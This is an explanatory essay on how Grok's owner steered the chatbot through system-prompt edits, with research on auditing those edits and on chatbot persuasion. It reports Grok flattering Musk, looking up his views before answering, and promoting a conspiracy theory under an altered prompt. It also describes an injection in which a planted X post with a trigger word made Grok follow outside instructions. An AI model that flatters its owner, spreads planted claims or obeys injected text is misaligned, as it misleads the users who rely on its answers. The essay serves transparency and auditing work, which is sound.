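Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda and now works at Georgetown University, was drafting an essay about Grok when xAI released its statement. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, she accepts that owners will always build their values into AI systems but wants them to do it openly. She asks companies to publish their system prompts and the prompts' version history. She also wants them to disclose when they have adjusted a model's behaviour by hand after training, for instance because of the news or an executive's decision. Finally, she asks for audit trails that would let outsiders reconstruct what a system had produced.

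DiResta added xAI's GitHub announcement just before sending the essay out. She thought it might be a good thing, or "transparency theater" that would end quickly if it embarrassed Musk. Instead, the embarrassment in July led xAI to publish more, and the updates stopped only months later, for reasons that are not public. Until then, they largely met her first demand because GitHub stores every version, though text like the July instruction never reached the repository.

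xAI's May promises did not cover changes to the model itself. According to The Decoder, tests in April 2025 showed that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, even though xAI said the prompt was the same as before. The Decoder suspected further training or some adjustment of the model's output. When somebody called for transparency about such methods, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

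That November, xAI (2025) gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users for two weeks, in what it called a "silent rollout". xAI disclosed this afterwards, and there is no sign that the test had a political purpose. But users had no way of knowing at the time that a different model might be answering their questions.

The South Africa replies that X deleted survive publicly mostly in screenshots and news reports. The closest thing to an audit trail that xAI has built since then is a public log on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by its language model, which opened in October 2025. The log shows what the model decided about corrections that readers suggested. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages and found no decisions from the previous three months.

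Older log entries had also changed. Many edits previously listed as accepted appeared as rejected after what seems to have been a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia in March 2026. The article on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from the launch week. Nine of them are now labeled "rejected", although the article seems to contain the changes.

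## How far an owner can steer a chatbot and its readers

Nobody outside xAI knows who wrote the instruction of 14 May 2025. A few weeks later, Musk himself began announcing changes to Grok. In June a user complained on X that the bot was too progressive, because it had said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that statement. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

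In September The New York Times published an attempt to measure the effect of such fixes. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through xAI's interface for programmers. They combined the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used at various dates, which let them recreate the bot's earlier behaviour.

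By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData, a website about statistics. Of the 41 answers, at least 21 had therefore moved in the direction Musk wanted and about 14 in the other.

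Grok's answer about political violence shifted toward Musk's view. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". By 6 July, xAI was instructing it to give politically incorrect answers, and it answered that the left had been "associated with more violent incidents". This does not strictly contradict the sentence that had started the complaint, which was about how deadly the incidents were rather than how many there were, but few readers would notice the difference.

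The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, so most of the slant came from a few lines of text. xAI could add or remove those lines within days, and on 15 July it restored an earlier prompt.

One of Musk's corrections concerned a question of opinion. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Afterwards Grok answered the same question with "low fertility rates", a particular concern of Musk's, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

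Grok's replies vary by chance, so two answers alone would prove little, but Musk had announced the change in advance and the new answer matched his known opinion. The change is a better example of an owner's power than the May episode, because nobody had to get around a review and no fact-checker could call the new answer false. The new answer also addressed the user's question, so a reader who hadn't seen the first one would have had no reason to suspect a correction.

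### Grok's deference to Musk

Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Grok's displayed reasoning shows that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, on the grounds that his stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then answered "Israel". For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

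Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt or the search tool's instructions. When he asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, he got a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. He concluded that the behaviour was probably unintended, and that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify him as the owner of the company that built it.

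xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said, "to align itself with the company". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had suggested something similar, as The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reports. In Ringer's view, Grok was interpreting the question as one about the position of xAI's leadership.

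In tests by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily, Grok looked up Musk's views only on certain questions and did not cite him in most cases. Asked about New York's mayoral election, it reviewed the polls and found no mention of the race in Musk's recent posts, but still noted that one candidate's plans "could conflict with Elon's vision". If xAI's explanation is right, an owner's opinions can shape a chatbot's answers even when nobody orders it, and a rule about who may edit the prompt does not prevent that.

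In November 2025 Grok began to praise Musk, calling him the "single greatest person in modern history", fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", which means users word their questions to trick a model into a bad answer. He has a point about some of the questions, since people who ask whether Musk would have been a better communist than Stalin are clearly hoping for a ridiculous reply. But Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* points out that many of the questions were straightforward and that the praise began around the time of the Grok 4.1 update.

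The update is the better explanation, because users had been trying to provoke Grok for years without getting this result. But Musk may not have asked for the praise, since it made him look foolish and xAI deleted many of the posts. Like Grok's searches for his opinions, the praise may have been a side effect of the model having information about who owned it.

### Loose control and quiet edits

Musk has repeatedly failed to get the chatbot he wanted. He promised that Grok 3 would be "based", slang for speaking one's mind regardless of what others think. Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025) reported that in early tests it answered controversial questions much like its predecessors and rivals, though it was sometimes readier to present both sides. The answers that moved left in the Times test are further evidence that Musk has struggled to get what he wanted.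 A model's answers depend on its training as well as its prompt, and a general instruction to distrust the media can have effects its author did not foresee.

Grok was still embarrassing its owner in November 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*, reports that Musk replied to a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade and asked Grok whether it was true. Grok rated it "mostly accurate". Another user then asked whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok answered yes, quoted several of the account's posts, and added that Musk had interacted with the account multiple times before. This is weaker evidence of Grok's independence from Musk than the headline suggests, because Grok had just endorsed the meme when Musk asked about it.

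Musk also shares control of Grok with anyone whose posts it reads. In February 2025 Willison described an experiment by Fabian Stelzer, who had posted instructions on X together with a made-up word. When a user later included that word in a question, Grok found the post and followed the instructions, writing a haiku that advertised an AI product. Unlike an outsider such as Stelzer, an owner can influence every conversation at once, but neither fully determines what Grok writes.

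This suggests that steering a chatbot is hard, but the known failures are a biased sample. Users spotted the February 2025 edit within days and the May edit within hours because both were clumsy. Musk made the same observation in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazis. He wrote that he was "glad that Google overplayed their hand" because this had made the company's bias "clear to all". DiResta quotes the remark in her essay on Grok and worries about an owner who steers a system quietly.

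The July prompt was already less obvious. It told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, which sounds like ordinary caution. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that users noticed a change in the answers, but they could also look up the new line on GitHub. If the prompt had been hidden, they would have had only the answers, and a person comparing two replies cannot tell a new instruction from random variation.

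Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, propose a statistical test for this problem. They adapted it from a method for detecting whether somebody has copied a company's secret prompt, and it needs nothing from the company except the chatbot's answers:

1. The auditor writes a few open-ended questions on a sensitive topic, puts each one to the chatbot several times, and keeps the answers. Later the auditor repeats the same questions.
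2. A separate language model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that answers with similar content get similar lists.
3. The auditor averages the embeddings of each batch and calculates how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, a program then mixes the old and new answers, deals them at random into two new groups, and calculates the similarity again. It does this many times.

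If the prompt has not changed, it should not matter which batch an answer came from, so the real batches should be about as similar to each other as the random groups are. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the random groups differ at least as much as the real batches do. If it is below 0.05, the auditor reports a change.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one experiment, the altered prompts told the model to believe a conspiracy theory but not to mention the belief. The test questions were about general politics and unrelated to the theory. The method still made at most two mistakes in 100 comparisons for each model. For Grok 4, they used xAI's published prompt and a version they had rewritten from a conservative Christian viewpoint. The method detected the change in all 37 comparisons where there was one and raised no false alarms in the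 other 13.

All 37 comparisons behind Grok's perfect score used the same rewritten prompt, so the score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers could not try the prompt from May, which xAI never released. The test is also so sensitive that even a spelling mistake in a prompt can set it off, so an alarm shows that something has changed but not that the change was political. An auditor who ran the test every week with a significance threshold of 0.05 would expect two or three false alarms a year, unless they corrected for the number of tests.

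Auditing the @grok bot would be harder still. Its answers draw on current posts and search results, so they change with the news. Using the API avoids this but leaves out the bot's own prompt, the part an auditor would want to watch. The method would be most useful alongside the prompts xAI publishes on GitHub. If the answers shifted while those prompts stayed the same, outsiders would at least know to ask xAI about a new model or an unpublished edit.

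### What readers come to believe

In warning about what "millions" believe, Tufekci assumes that a steered chatbot changes minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

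Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's attitudes already differ. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, over ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects amount to about 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

The covert effect was probably small because people seldom talk to a chatbot about any particular economic policy. Whoever changed Grok's prompt in May avoided that problem, perhaps by accident, since the bot brought up South Africa no matter what people asked. But this is also why everybody noticed. An owner can reach more people by forcing a topic into every conversation, but doing so makes the steering obvious.

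The experiment makes the worst reading of Tufekci's "millions" implausible. A secret edit to a prompt will not change the views of a large part of the public in a day, and probably not in two months. An effect of 1 percentage point could still matter, because about 10,000 in a million users would answer differently, and some elections are closer than that.

Earlier studies had found much larger effects, but they generally assigned people to a conversation with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that the models moved people's views about 5 points more, but argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies. One reason for the gap, according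 to Velez and colleagues, is that a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that Grok was the least persuasive of the models they tested.

Many Grok users are in a different situation from the participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Those participants already had a view on the policy, and the chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring it up. A person who tags @grok under a post about farm murders and asks "is this true?" has raised the topic, often knows little about it, and wants a verdict. Requests like this are the bot's main use. A slanted answer to one might be more persuasive than a remark slipped into a chat about something else, but Velez and colleagues did not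 measure this.

"White genocide" is also a conspiracy theory, whereas the experiment was about economic policy. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. Models instructed to promote the theory raised belief in it substantially, and participants rated them as more informative than the models that argued against it. These conversations were also assigned, so the effect may differ in size in everyday use. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief. An instruction to give only accurate information made the promotion far less effective, but it protects users only as long as the operator leaves it in the prompt.

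A chatbot's influence also depends on whether people know it is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine with a fixed position.

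Users are harder to persuade when they can see what the operator has told the chatbot to do. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, while a simple label made little difference. xAI publishes the same kind of information on GitHub, but people reading a reply on X do not see it.

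### Objections to the power itself

Small effects would not reassure several critics of xAI. Gary Marcus, in *Has Grok lost its mind and mind-melded with its owner?*, had warned in February 2025 that Musk would try to manipulate people's thoughts through Grok. He was responding partly to a screenshot Musk had posted of a very biased answer about the news site The Information. By May, Marcus suspected that Musk might have faked the screenshot, and he was also unsure how far to trust Grok's account of its instructions. He still thought it was only a matter of time before "powerful people are going to use LLMs to shape your ideas".

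The Times analysis has since confirmed part of this prediction by showing that xAI rewrote Grok's prompt after Musk complained about its politics. It is less clear whether the rewriting shaped anyone's ideas. A commenter under Marcus's essay suggested a slower strategy, in which a company first makes its chatbot as truthful as it can and adjusts the errors only once people trust it. The eight-week experiment cannot rule this out because it used a custom-built chatbot, not one people had relied on for years.

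Foulds, Feldman and Pan (2025) explain in *Grok's 'white genocide' responses show how generative AI can be weaponized* that the techniques companies use to stop chatbots from producing hate speech or helping criminals can also make them produce propaganda. These techniques, known as alignment, are filtering training data, training models on human ratings and writing system prompts. Foulds and colleagues report that independent researchers got replies similar to Grok's by adding a short text that told a model to treat the claims of white genocide as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". This fits xAI's admission that Grok's prompt had been changed.

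Foulds and colleagues are less convincing on the scale of the harm. About 3% of employees click on links in fraudulent emails, and they warn that a similar share of users might fall for a manipulative chatbot, some of them to the point of violence. But adopting a political belief usually takes more than the moment of carelessness it takes to click on a link. Their main point, which does not depend on the figure, is that making models harder to steer is not a solution, because a company that could not steer its chatbot towards propaganda could not have stopped it from praising Hitler either. They call for transparency, regulation and AI tools that warn users of manipulation.

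The philosopher Nicholas Kreuder argues that a chatbot's owner can harm its users without persuading anyone. Kreuder (2025), in *Grok, Is This True?*, starts from the republican idea of freedom, that people are unfree if their prospects depend on someone else's arbitrary preferences. He imagines a student whose rich but capricious uncle pays for medical school. Even if the uncle never stops paying, he dominates the student, who must always take care not to annoy him. People who rely on a chatbot to find out what is true depend in the same way on whoever can rewrite its prompt, even if they never do.

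One could say the same of newspapers and encyclopedias, whose owners also have opinions, but Kreuder answers that chatbots have "changing outputs". A printed book stays the same after it is sold, while a company can alter a chatbot between one question and the next, and its users may never find out. The May episode was a change of this kind, although users found out about it at once.

The strength of the argument depends on how much people rely on a chatbot. It hardly applies to the many users who tried the @grok bot only once, but it applies much better to someone who takes every question to the same chatbot. Kreuder expects more people to do this as relying on these tools weakens their ability to do research themselves. They can leave Grok if they distrust Musk, but the company behind the next chatbot can change its prompt just as easily.
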